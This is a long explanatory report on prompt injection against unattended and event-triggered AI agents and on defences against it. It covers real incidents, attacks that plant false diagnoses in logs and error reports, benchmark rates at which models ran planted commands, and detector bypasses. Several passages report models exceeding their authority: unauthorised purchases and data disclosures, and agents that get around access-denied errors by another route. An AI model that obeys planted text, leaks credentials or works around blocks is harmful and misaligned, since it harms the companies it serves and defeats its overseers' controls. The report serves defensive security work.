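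Khan calls the triage job the most obvious way in for the thief but does not claim proof. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used an AI tool to search public archives of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue with hostile instructions in its title. An unknown user had opened it on 28 January, 12 minutes after copying the project, then renamed it "user error" and closed it about five minutes later. The same user opened and closed more test issues until 31 January. Khan had separately noticed suspicious failures in the nightly job from 31 January on. Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, attributes the theft to this user with high confidence. However, the scripts the attack downloaded are gone, so the step from the issue to the stolen token is a reconstruction.

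The case shows the advantages an attacker gains when no user is present. The attacker chose the moment, repeated the attempt over several days, and left traces that Cline apparently did not act on at the time.

Cline has since removed its AI triage jobs and stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also replaced the long-lived npm token with a method that ties each published version to a specific run of the publishing job.

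#### ShareLeak

ShareLeak resembles the email attack but uses a form instead of an email. TechTarget reports that the security company Capsule found the flaw in Copilot Studio, where text in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, could lead an agent to disclose customer data. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) implies that the submitted form started the run. According to stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the flaw's public record dates from 22 January 2026, about nine months after Microsoft fixed the email attack. This gives some support to Zenity's prediction that problems would continue after the earlier fix, although the two flaws may have different technical causes.

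### Attacks that waited for a user

ForcedLeak was a vulnerability in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. According to The Hacker News (2025), the security company Noma reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and it had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. An attacker filled in a company's public form for sales enquiries and included instructions for the agent. The agent did not act on them until an employee asked it about that sales lead.

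Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that the agent's answer then contained an image whose web address included the email addresses of other leads. Browsers request images automatically when they display a page, so displaying the answer would send the data to whoever ran the image's site. Even an employee who read the answer carefully would be too late to stop it. Salesforce restricted which sites could supply images, but its list of allowed sites contained an address that the attack could use.

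Salesforce corrected the list and then added a broader restriction. Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the patches stop agents' output from going to untrusted web addresses. The patches do not stop hostile text in an enquiry from reaching the model, which may still act on it in other ways.

The same form can feed an agent that waits for a user to start the run or one that starts by itself, depending on how the company sets it up. Salesforce says its own sales agent now follows up every lead autonomously, after 100 million leads had gone unanswered over 25 years. Text typed into an enquiry form can therefore reach a run that no employee requested. This doesn't show that ForcedLeak worked against that agent, but a company that later automates its follow-up can't rely on an employee having to ask the agent a question first.

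Capsule also found PipeLeak in Agentforce. According to CSO Online, PipeLeak used a public lead form too, and it needed a request from an employee. Salesforce addressed the flaw and recommended settings that keep a person involved. Critics objected that involving a person defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent.

EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is harder to classify as event-triggered because it may have needed a prompt from the user. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, implies that it did by contrasting it with a later attack that needs no prompt.

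### Is injection a bypass of authorisation?

Microsoft's 2025 fix apparently filtered incoming text, Salesforce's restricted where data could go, and Cline's removed the agent's access. Surapani and colleagues would favour Cline's approach, because they see prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation. The agent is allowed to read an email, but the email's author has no right to give it orders. If the agent obeys, an unauthorised person has used its authority. On this view, the possible damage depends on what the agent can do at that moment, and hardly at all on how clever the text is. A company should therefore consider the worst action that outside text could cause.

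When an event-triggered agent follows planted text, it acts under the company's standing authorisation, whereas a chat agent acts under the authority of the user who made the request. This can make an attack harder to spot. If a user asks for a calendar summary and the agent starts emailing customer records, the mismatch is obvious. But a standing instruction to set up whatever the job requires is so broad that a hostile request for payroll access can look like ordinary work.

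The Cline case supports the argument. Rizwan writes that giving a model shell access while it reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Without that access, the same title could have done little more than produce a strange comment on an issue. Zenity's email could not have obtained customer records from an agent with no connection to them. But the Cline case also shows that it is hard to know what an agent can do. Someone reviewing the triage job's permissions would have seen nothing about publishing software, because the route to publishing ran through a shared cache.

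Capsule's warning about the "lethal trifecta", which TechTarget reports, applies the same idea more narrowly, to agents that have access to sensitive data, read untrusted content and can communicate externally. An agent that lacks one of the three is much less useful for stealing data, but it can still do other damage. For example, the new-starter agent could give an attacker's account access to payroll without sending anything outside the company.

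In the payroll example, the directory runs its check as usual and the agent passes, so the word "bypass" is slightly misleading. If a company responds by checking the agent's permissions more strictly without narrowing them, the same attack will still succeed.

The public record for ShareLeak classifies the flaw differently, as an exposure of information and a command injection, in which software builds a command from outside input without neutralising characters that have a special meaning. Bargury found that, in the two days before the Cline attack, the user behind it had tried the older kind of command injection on a test project at the software company New Relic, where an automated job inserted the names of code branches into shell commands. A programmer can fix that flaw by making the shell treat the name as plain text. A sentence in a notes field has no special characters to neutralise,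 because it influences the model through its ordinary meaning. "Command injection" describes how the text becomes an instruction, but it suggests a remedy that does not exist for language models, which is a good reason to prefer the authorisation view when deciding what to fix.

However, that view rests mainly on reasoning and individual cases. Surapani and colleagues note that no standard benchmark scores defences by how much authority injected text can reach. Existing tests mostly count how often an attack succeeds, so a leaked telephone list counts the same as a deleted database.

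The view also helps less when the attacker wants something the agent is supposed to do. Suppose an agent ranks job applicants, and one CV contains hidden text that makes the model rank that applicant first. The agent may rank applicants in any order, so its permissions allow this ranking. A company could prevent it only by taking the task away from the agent. Surapani and colleagues suggest checking where the content behind an action came from, and whether that source is entitled to cause the action. But a CV is supposed to influence the ranking, so the check would face the original problem of separating an applicant's qualifications from an applicant's instructions.

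An agent that investigates production exceptions can cause harm even if it can only read telemetry and write to a ticket. Hostile text could lead it to blame the wrong software update. An engineer who trusts the ticket might then use their own permissions to remove a working security fix.

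## How can root-cause analysis leak credentials?

An agent that investigates production exceptions has to read many sources, because nobody knows in advance where the fault lies. Much of what it reads contains passwords, keys and tokens. The agent then writes a report, which is usually open to more people than the sources are. It can leak a credential by accident if it quotes the credential in a ticket as evidence. An outsider can also cause a leak by planting text in the telemetry that leads the agent to send a credential somewhere.

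### From the exception to the ticket

Suppose the online shop's payment service loses contact with its database at 02:10. The connection software raises an exception, and the error message includes the connection string, which contains the database's address, user name and password. The service writes the message to its log. Payments fail, and the monitoring system sends an alert that starts the agent's run.

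"AIOps" is the industry term for using AI to run computer systems. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, divides a run like this into activation, analysis and the submission of a solution. During analysis, the agent queries logs, metrics and traces (records of a request's path through several services). Many agents can also run commands on the company's servers.

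*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that slows down after a routine release. The agent looks up recent changes and the service's owner, then runs a few queries that help distinguish the possible causes. Any of these steps can bring a secret into the model's input.

| What the agent reads | Why it reads this | Secret it may find |
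|---|---|---|
| Logs | To find the first error | A password in an error message, or a customer's login token in a recorded request |
| Environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts | To check which database the service uses | Keys for the payment provider or the cloud account |
| Configuration and recent code changes | To see what changed before the failure | A password that a programmer saved with the code |
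| Output from the last software build | To check that the release installed correctly | A token that the build system printed |
| The machine the agent itself runs on | To find out why one of its tools failed | The agent's own tokens for the monitoring and ticket systems |

The last row applies mainly to agents that can run commands. The software around the model usually keeps the agent's tokens and adds them to each call without showing them to the model. But a command that lists the machine's environment variables can print the tokens.

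At 02:25 the agent writes its findings into the incident ticket. Suppose eight engineers can read the payment service's logs, while 300 employees and contractors, including those eight, can read tickets. If the ticket quotes the error message in full, another 292 people can now read the database password. The agent had permission to read the log and write to the ticket, but neither permission check compares who can read the log with who can read the ticket.

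The agent's report rarely goes only to the ticket. It may also go to a chat channel, into email notifications and, as Pasquini and colleagues note, to a second agent that carries out the repair. The company that hosts the model also receives everything the model reads.

### Leaks without an attacker

A good incident report quotes the error, so an agent that copies a connection string into a ticket may be doing what its author wanted, even if the string contains a password. The author could tell the agent to leave out passwords, but the model would have to recognise each one. This is harder with a database password, which may look like any other word, than with a cloud key, which often has a distinctive format.

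There is little public evidence on how often this happens. Datadog Security Labs' *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* mentions an analysis that found real credentials, tokens and personal information in publicly available agent trajectories, the step-by-step records of agents' runs. But the finding does not include a rate per investigation, and a secret in a run's record has not necessarily reached a ticket.

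If the company's agent carries out 40 investigations a day and copies a working credential into one ticket in 500, it leaks about 29 credentials a year. At one ticket in 50,000, it leaks roughly one credential every three years. A company can measure how often its agent does this by putting 100 fake passwords into the telemetry of a test system, causing faults, and searching the resulting tickets for those passwords.

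Deleting the password from the ticket doesn't undo the leak, because email notifications and search indexes may hold copies. The company has to replace the password, which for a payment database could mean another interruption.

The run's record needs protection too, because the search results it keeps for auditors can include the connection string. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, suggest storing the full text that reviewers need in an encrypted or access-controlled store. This limits who can read a secret in the record but doesn't stop the agent from writing it in the ticket.

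### Who can write to telemetry?

Customers can get text into a payment service's log even though they can't edit it directly. When a request fails, the service often logs what the customer sent, because engineers need the input to reproduce the fault. Similarly, if someone on a social network tries to follow a user who doesn't exist, the log may record the name they typed. That person could enter a paragraph of advice to whoever reads the log instead of a name.

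Pasquini and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically. It explores a site's public pages, then sends malformed requests that carry the attacker's text in page addresses, form entries and headers (technical information sent with each request). On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry records containing the text. The attacker needed no privileged access and no knowledge of the agent.

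Security engineers have long known about log injection, in which an attacker forges or cuts off log entries. The usual defence, enforcing the log's format, does not help here because the planted text leaves the format intact and affects only a reader that treats it as true.

Some fields are safer than others because outsiders can't choose what they contain. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) separate the fields that a cloud provider fills in from those that the client supplies. For the payment service, the company's own systems supply the time and the error code, while a visitor chooses the page address and the browser's description of itself. Manivannan and Alharthi built an agent that investigates whenever someone touches a decoy, a storage area that no legitimate user has a reason to open. Intruders can choose the names of files there, and the provider records those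 names word for word. The researchers specify how to keep such text apart from the agent's instructions, but acknowledge that their prototype doesn't yet do this and shouldn't be put into production until it does.

Outsiders can also send error reports directly. Sentry, a service that collects such reports from software, needs to receive reports of errors that occur in customers' browsers, so a website's code includes a Sentry key, called a DSN, that any visitor can read. The key identifies the project that a report belongs to but does not prove that any program failed. Sentry documents the key as safe to publish because it allows someone to send reports but not to read them. That was reasonable when only people read the reports, since the worst likely result was many junk reports. If an agent reads them, anyone with the key can send text to the agent.

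The planted text has no effect until the agent reads it. Pasquini and colleagues found that runs start from an alert, a ticket, or a schedule. An attacker can cause an alert by requesting enough missing pages or failing enough logins. In the researchers' demonstration, the requests that planted the text also produced enough errors to raise the alert. If the agent runs on a schedule, the attacker only has to wait for the next run.

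### A false diagnosis works better than an order

In the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the attacker plants text that offers a plausible cause for the fault and a matching repair that weakens the system. The text does not tell the agent to abandon its task. According to the planted text in the demonstration, the web server was causing requests to fail and should be upgraded from a software source that the attacker had chosen. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o found this text on the fifth of six steps and recommended the upgrade.

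The researchers call this "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking means reaching a goal through an unintended shortcut. Here, the agent's goal is to find a cause and a fix, and the attacker supplies both ready-made. More traditional injected instructions mostly failed against the same agents, which usually flagged them as suspicious.

The agent also made the false diagnosis more convincing by looking up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and adding it to the report. An engineer who checks that detail will find it correct, and may then trust the rest. If the company installs the attacker's software, that software can probably read the server's environment variables, including any keys for the cloud account.

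In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied a related risk in security monitoring, where an attacker who has broken in may want the report to leave out the break-in. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini synthetic security logs and asked it to classify them, summarise them or recommend a response. The model had no tools. For each of these three tasks, they tested four kinds of planted text against four ways of preparing the input or restricting the output, for a total of 48 combinations. Each combination used 200 logs, 120 of them malicious.

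Text that simply told the model to ignore earlier instructions never got a malicious log classified as harmless. Text that claimed to come from a security administrator succeeded 68% of the time when the model had no protection. Summaries were easier to manipulate, and text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a reassuring verdict succeeded 96% of the time. The manipulated summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but seldom called the event harmless outright.

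An incident report is mostly summary, so this result matters for the production-exception agent. If an attacker has already stolen the database password, a summary that omits the theft gives the company no reason to replace it. But the study did not measure leaked credentials, and it used one small model on invented logs. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier research, which predicted that blunt orders would succeed 92% of the time, but the real model's rate was zero. Attack success rates evidently don't carry over well from one model to another.

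### How often do models run planted commands?

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tests a more direct risk, that an agent runs a command it finds in a log. Its 42 test texts are realistic AWS logs, error reports and build output. Ten are harmless controls. The other 32 contain commands that would, for example, widen an account's permissions, send data out, steal credentials or run an attacker's program.

Shah gave eight models three tools for reading this material and two for running commands. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing took effect. Each model saw each text five times, which makes 160 attempts per model on the 32 attacks. The instructions varied in three ways:

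- Active: the agent can run commands to investigate and fix problems.
- Passive: the same, but with an instruction not to carry out any fixes.
- Encouraged: the agent must use its tools and should carry out any fix it identifies.

The main measure was how often a model's first dangerous command was an exact copy of the planted one. Shah also counted how often a model tried any dangerous command, including ones it made up.

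| Model | Planted command, active | Any dangerous command, active | Planted command, passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next (Alibaba) | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B (Mistral) | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
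| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The instruction not to carry out fixes helped a lot, and a company that wants only a diagnosis should use it, since it has no drawback. But even with it, Llama ran the planted command in 48 of 160 attempts, so the instruction is no substitute for removing the tool.

Shah reports results in the encouraged condition only for the six attack texts meant to make the model run an attacker's program. Gemini ran the program in all 30 attempts and GPT-4o in 28. Neither Claude model ran it under any instructions.

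A model that recognised an attack could still do damage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted text in 115 of 160 attempts, but tried a dangerous command of its own in 31. In one case, Gemini removed a suspicious web address from the planted command and ran the rest, which would have changed a live setting. GPT-4o resisted one crude text in all five attempts, but always followed another that cited an invented company procedure, also in five attempts. Devstral's stated reason for a planted command was that "[t]he resolution is documented in the logs".

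The controls contain no planted text, only ordinary errors and, in some cases, notes on completed repairs. In the active condition, Llama tried dangerous commands in 44% of attempts on the controls, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18%. Opus's rate was slightly lower on the attack texts, so planted text can't explain most of its dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried none on the controls, so the planted text probably did affect its behaviour, even though it never copied the command.

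Credential theft was only one of several goals, so none of these percentages is a rate of credential theft. Shah wrote the texts by hand and used simple pattern matching, which he calls brittle, to classify commands as dangerous. His confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because he treated all 160 attempts as independent although each text appears five times. He ran the tests on 9 and 10 April 2026, when Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o were already well over a year old. He did not test commercial investigation agents, many of which have narrower tools.

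### Detectors and cleaned telemetry

Cloud companies sell detectors that look for injected instructions before a model reads them. Shah found that Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attack texts and Google's Model Armor caught none. ProtectAI's open-source classifier caught one and raised a false alarm on a control. Amazon's detector does not inspect the results of tool calls, so Shah overstates the finding by claiming that log formatting "defeats" all three cloud providers' detectors.

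The detectors did recognise the same texts once Shah removed the log formatting. He suggests that developers train these classifiers mainly on obvious commands, and that timestamps, service names and lists of function calls make a planted repair look routine. Pasquini and colleagues report that their planted diagnoses also got past Microsoft's detector and one from Meta. Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that "safety guardrail bypasses in our AI products are not in scope" for its reward programme.

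Checking the agent's commands before they run worked somewhat better, because dangerous commands often contain recognisable patterns. But a leak into a ticket involves no such command, because the software treats posting a comment as the same kind of action whether or not the comment contains the database password.

Pasquini and colleagues take another approach with AIOpsShield, a program that cleans telemetry before the agent reads it. It relies on telemetry having a predictable structure and on text from users seldom mattering to the diagnosis. The researchers report that it blocked their telemetry attacks without affecting the agent's normal performance. This is encouraging, although the same researchers designed both the attacks and the defence.

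User text can sometimes help explain a failure. If the payment service fails whenever a customer's surname contains an apostrophe, the surname is the best clue, and cleaning could remove it. This kind of cleaning would also probably leave the password in the connection string, because the company's own software wrote that text. A company therefore needs a separate way to find secrets in text its own software writes.

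Simple keyword filters are much less reliable. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, planted text that imitated the end of a log distorted 96% of summaries without protection, and still distorted 27% when software labelled each field as untrusted data and replaced suspicious phrases. Forcing the model to choose between fixed answers reduced this to 38%. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of attack, these defences cut the attack success rate from 26.6% to between 11.8% and 17.3%.

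### Agentjacking and Ghostjacking

Tenet Security, a start-up that sells protection against compromised agents, demonstrated attacks on widely used tools. Unless noted otherwise, the figures below are its own. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), which it published on 9 June, describes a technique it calls Agentjacking:

1. The attacker finds a company's public Sentry key in the code of its website.
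2. The attacker uses the key to send a fake error report that includes a supposed solution.
3. A developer asks a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, to look into errors in Sentry.
4. The agent fetches the report through a connector that links it to Sentry, takes the solution for Sentry's own advice, and runs the attacker's program on the developer's computer.

The program runs with the developer's rights, so it can reach environment variables that hold cloud keys and GitHub tokens, as well as the credentials the developer uses to change code. Tenet says it found 2,388 exposed organisations and saw more than 100 agents act on planted errors in controlled tests.

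SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports that Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June and that Sentry added a content filter. The account of Sentry's response comes from Tenet, via the news site Hackread. A filter could stop the wording Tenet used, but LogJack's results give little reason to expect it to catch planted advice in general.

According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the agents ran the attacker's code even after being told to ignore it. In LogJack, an instruction not to carry out fixes stopped most models almost completely. These results seem to conflict, but LogJack's passive instruction ruled out all repairs, while a developer who asks an agent to fix an error wants it to act.

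On 9 August, Tenet presented a successor called Ghostjacking at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas. The attack used planted text in three services:

- Cloudflare filters and routes web traffic. Its firewall blocked a hostile request and logged it word for word. An agent that reviewed the blocked request then changed the company's domain settings, which could send its web and email traffic to the attacker.
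- Datadog has keys for websites that are meant only for sending data. With one of these, the researchers planted a fake urgent alert. Claude Code read it, ran the attacker's program and sent out environment secrets and cloud credentials.
- Sentry has an agent of its own, called Seer. It read a fake report and adopted the false solution as its own finding. A coding agent then trusted Seer and ran the attacker's program.

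The Datadog test most closely matches the production-exception example, because planted telemetry led directly to stolen credentials. The Sentry test is relevant to companies that pass one agent's report to another. The advice came from an anonymous error report, but by the time the coding agent saw it, it seemed to come from a trusted colleague.

SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the Cloudflare attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In LogJack, the same model never ran a planted command. One likely reason is that Shah used fixed texts, while Tenet could adapt its wording. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes Tenet describing a laboratory test in which one AI system wrote attacks on another, and each refusal revealed wording that the target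 would accept. A perfect score on a fixed benchmark is therefore only limited evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can keep trying. The 90% figure is also uncertain. If Tenet made only ten attempts, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to nearly 100%.

Claims about how many companies are at risk need more caution. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. But its figures, 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog, are the shares of those companies that use each service. Tenet found 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies. Tenet also counted nearly 2,400 Sentry keys, but that count does not show how many of the companies with those keys let an agent act on the reports.

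Tenet reported its findings to all three companies in June. According to Tenet, they fixed what they could, but the platforms acknowledge that they can't remove the underlying weakness themselves. Sentry can't easily tell a fake browser error from a real one, and Cloudflare's customers want its firewall to log what it blocks.

### Investigations that nobody requested

In the Agentjacking scenario and all three Ghostjacking demonstrations, a person had asked an agent to review errors or blocked requests. The other tests also differ from an unattended commercial product in some way:

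| Test | Agent | What started the run | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues' demonstration | A research agent | An alert that the attack caused | A harmful repair |
| LogJack | Eight models in a test program | The test program | An attempt to run a planted command |
| Poisoning the Watchtower | One model without tools | The test program | A missing or softened finding |
| Agentjacking | Coding agents | A developer's request | The attacker's program on the developer's computer |
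| Ghostjacking | Coding agents | An analyst's or engineer's request | Changed domain settings or stolen credentials |

Datadog and AWS document that their agents start investigations unprompted, and Microsoft reports that Azure SRE Agent has resolved incidents without human intervention. So the conditions for an unattended attack all exist, but these tests do not establish that any of the three products is vulnerable. In Tenet's Datadog test, the victim was Claude Code reading Datadog's data, not Datadog's own agent. The models the researchers name are also from April 2026 or earlier, so a company that sets up an agent today may see quite different rates.

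How a product starts a run can make an attack easier or harder. Datadog's agent ignores repeat notifications, so an attacker who wants a second run on the same monitor probably has to let the monitor recover and then cause another alert. AWS's agent can add a related incident to an ongoing investigation, which might let an attacker introduce new text partway through.

An unattended run isn't necessarily more dangerous than one a developer requests. A coding agent often works with all of the developer's rights, and the developer may approve its commands without reading them, while the production-exception agent might only be able to read telemetry and write to a ticket. As Shah points out, planted text can't make such an agent run an attacker's program or widen anyone's permissions.

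An agent doing root-cause analysis can leak a credential if an attacker plants text that leads it to include the payment service's settings in its report. The agent could then copy the payment provider's key into the ticket. An outsider gains nothing from this if only employees can read tickets. But some companies investigate faults in public issue trackers, or copy findings into replies to the customers who reported the faults, and the attacker could be one of those customers.

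## What technical limits keep an unattended agent within its authority?

Training a model to ignore planted instructions is the defence that takes the least work for a company, because the model's developer does the training. It can't be the only defence, since an attacker may get hundreds of attempts. A company can also put limits around the model, or build the agent so that outside text never determines which action it takes.

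### How well do current models resist?

The security company Gray Swan tests how well models resist indirect prompt injection while they write code, call tools or operate a computer. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 and several rival models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks. The table shows how often at least one attack succeeded.

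| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not given | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | not given | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | not given | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | not given | 8.5% | OpenAI |

The two companies' figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by seven percentage points, so their tests evidently differed and the table can compare Opus 5 with Astra only roughly. The improvement within each company is clearer. In OpenAI's own tests with an automated attacker, Sol resisted 96.23% of planted instructions and Astra resisted 99.79%, which cuts failures by a factor of about 18. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every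 injection test it includes. Anthropic released newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so these figures will soon be out of date.

Results also depend heavily on the setting. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. VentureBeat also reports that safeguards around the model cut the success rate against Anthropic's browser agent, running Opus 4.8, from 31.5% to 0.5%. A company that builds its own agent on the same model may not get those safeguards.

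The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 across 129 test scenarios. That result is statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. It also may not apply to an agent that reads the logs of a failing payment service, which is a different setting from browser use.

### What 0.2% means when an attacker can keep trying

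Suppose an outsider manages to plant text in all 40 of the investigations that the production-exception agent carries out each day. In 12.5 days, the outsider gets 500 attempts. If each has an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But the attempts are probably not independent. If they were, a 0.2% success rate for one attempt would imply a 3.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, but Anthropic measured 2.0%. Successes seem to cluster, which would happen if some set-ups were much easier to attack than others. For example, both of Anthropic's figures would fit if 3.3% of set-ups were vulnerable, with each attempt on those having a 6.1% chance of success, and attacks on the rest never succeeded. In that case, 500 attempts against a randomly chosen company would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once.

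This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company with a vulnerable set-up would face a 96% chance of a successful attack within 50 attempts, and a company can't tell from the system card whether its set-up is vulnerable. An attacker who tried 1,000 companies would find about 33 vulnerable ones. The older results for Opus 4.6 flatten in the same way, but at a much higher level. At a 17.8% success rate per attempt, an attacker would be nearly certain to succeed within 25 attempts if each attempt were independent, but VentureBeat gives 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards.

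Neither calculation allows for an attacker who rewords the text after each refusal, as Tenet's researchers did.

A model can also exceed its authority when nobody has planted malicious instructions. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. When Astra had no policy on when to ask the user, 3.4% of its runs ended in an outcome such as an unauthorised purchase or a disclosure of data, down from 18.8% for Sol. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

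### Narrowing what the agent can reach

A standing instruction such as "never restart a production service" limits the agent only if the model follows it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files that people write for agents, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model. Rules added during a run can also be lost, because the software often replaces earlier messages with a summary when the run gets long. In another study they cite, the summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Keeping the constraints in a separate list preserved most of them.

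The simplest limit on an agent triggered by production exceptions is to give it read-only tools. "Read-only" still needs a narrow definition, because a role that can read every setting can read the passwords among them. The agent usually needs to know only that a password changed and when (for example, the database password at 01:55). A better tool would return each setting's name, version and time of last change, but withhold its value.

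The company can also issue a credential for one event. When the payment service's alert arrives at 02:10, a small program outside the model could issue a token that lasts 30 minutes and covers the telemetry of the payment service, its database and the two other services it calls. The program has to take the service's name from a field that the monitoring system fills in. If it used the error message instead, an outsider who can write to that message could choose which systems the agent may read. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, makes the general point that information can help with a decision without giving authority for it.

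Some schemes in the survey choose a token's scope by matching the available permissions to a description of the task. This is flexible, but a model may be making the choice. Other schemes use cryptography to guarantee only that nobody who receives a token can widen its scope before passing it on. Zhou and Zhang also describe MiniScope, in which an intermediary keeps the credentials and makes the calls, so the agent never holds a reusable one. A command that lists the machine's environment variables then wouldn't print the agent's tokens.

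Narrow scopes will sometimes block a legitimate investigation, because the fault may lie in a service the agent's token doesn't cover. The agent could then request a wider token. The request could be granted automatically under a fixed rule if the company's own dependency map lists that service, and otherwise an engineer would decide.

Telemetry can expose passwords to an agent that has no permission to read settings, so a program should remove secrets before the model sees the text. Database passwords may have no recognisable format, but the program can search the text for the passwords the company has on file. If it replaces each one with a label such as "database password, version 6", the agent can still notice that the service is using an old password. This method misses secrets that the company doesn't have on file, such as a customer's login token, and secrets that software has encoded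 in another form. The program also becomes an attractive target for attackers, because it needs access to every password it looks for.

Restricting outbound connections limits the damage if a secret gets through. For example, the agent's machine might be able to contact only the monitoring system, the code store, the ticket system and the model provider. Such a list can fail, as in Salesforce's ForcedLeak case, where the attack could use one of the allowed addresses. A secret can also leak through a destination that is meant to be allowed. If customers can read the tickets, blocking every other website won't stop them from seeing a secret the agent writes in one.

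### Checking each action before it happens

Permissions usually cover a kind of action, such as restarting services. A policy check can look at the particular action and the circumstances. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a program that does this between the agent and the systems it acts on. If the production-exception agent proposed restarting the payment service, the check would go like this:

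1. The agent's proposal goes to Faramesh instead of straight to the server.
2. Faramesh rewrites the proposal in a standard form and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. In Fatmi's example, three versions of the same email, with the fields in a different order or a stray space, produce the same hash.
3. Faramesh evaluates the action against the current version of the policy and a record of the system's state. The policy can permit the action, refuse it or defer it to a person. If the policy is missing or the check fails, the action does not go ahead.
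4. Faramesh adds the decision to a ledger. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, which makes later alterations visible.
5. If the policy permits the action, Faramesh issues a signed permit that contains the hash. The server accepts no restart without a permit. A permit for restarting the payment service won't work for the database, because the hash is different.

Fatmi, who works for the company that makes Faramesh, tested it on a single computer. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, so speed should not be an obstacle. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, and neither did any of 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy. However, Fatmi also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, defined as the share of attempts that did not execute without a valid permit. Taken literally, this means about seven in 10,000 attempts executed without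 a permit, which fits poorly with the other results. He attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, but if nobody can bypass the system, as claimed, coverage should be exactly 1.

Step 5 is essential, but a company can't add it everywhere. An outside ticket service, for example, won't check Faramesh's signature. For such services, the company can give the credential only to the checking program, so the agent can't reach the service any other way.

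The company still has to write the policy. Shah suggests approving reads automatically, holding writes for a person to approve, and blocking shell commands and changes to access rights. He argues that this would have stopped most of the attacks in LogJack, whether or not anyone noticed the planted text. He did not test such a policy, but the reasoning is sound because most of those attacks needed an action the policy forbids.

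A rule that checks each action separately can miss a harmful combination. For example, an agent might safely read a customer table or post to a public issue tracker, but posting after reading the table could expose customer data. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that record earlier actions and check the sequence. These systems work only if they capture every action, which is difficult when one call triggers others in a different system.

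The agent may also look for a way around a refusal. OpenAI tested how models respond to restrictions, such as access-denied errors, during office work. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to complete the task another way in 64% of runs, and Astra did in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its usual outer controls. Still, if the policy blocks a restart, the agent might edit a setting that makes the service restart by itself. The policy therefore has to cover every way of causing a restart, and someone has to know what those ways are to write it.

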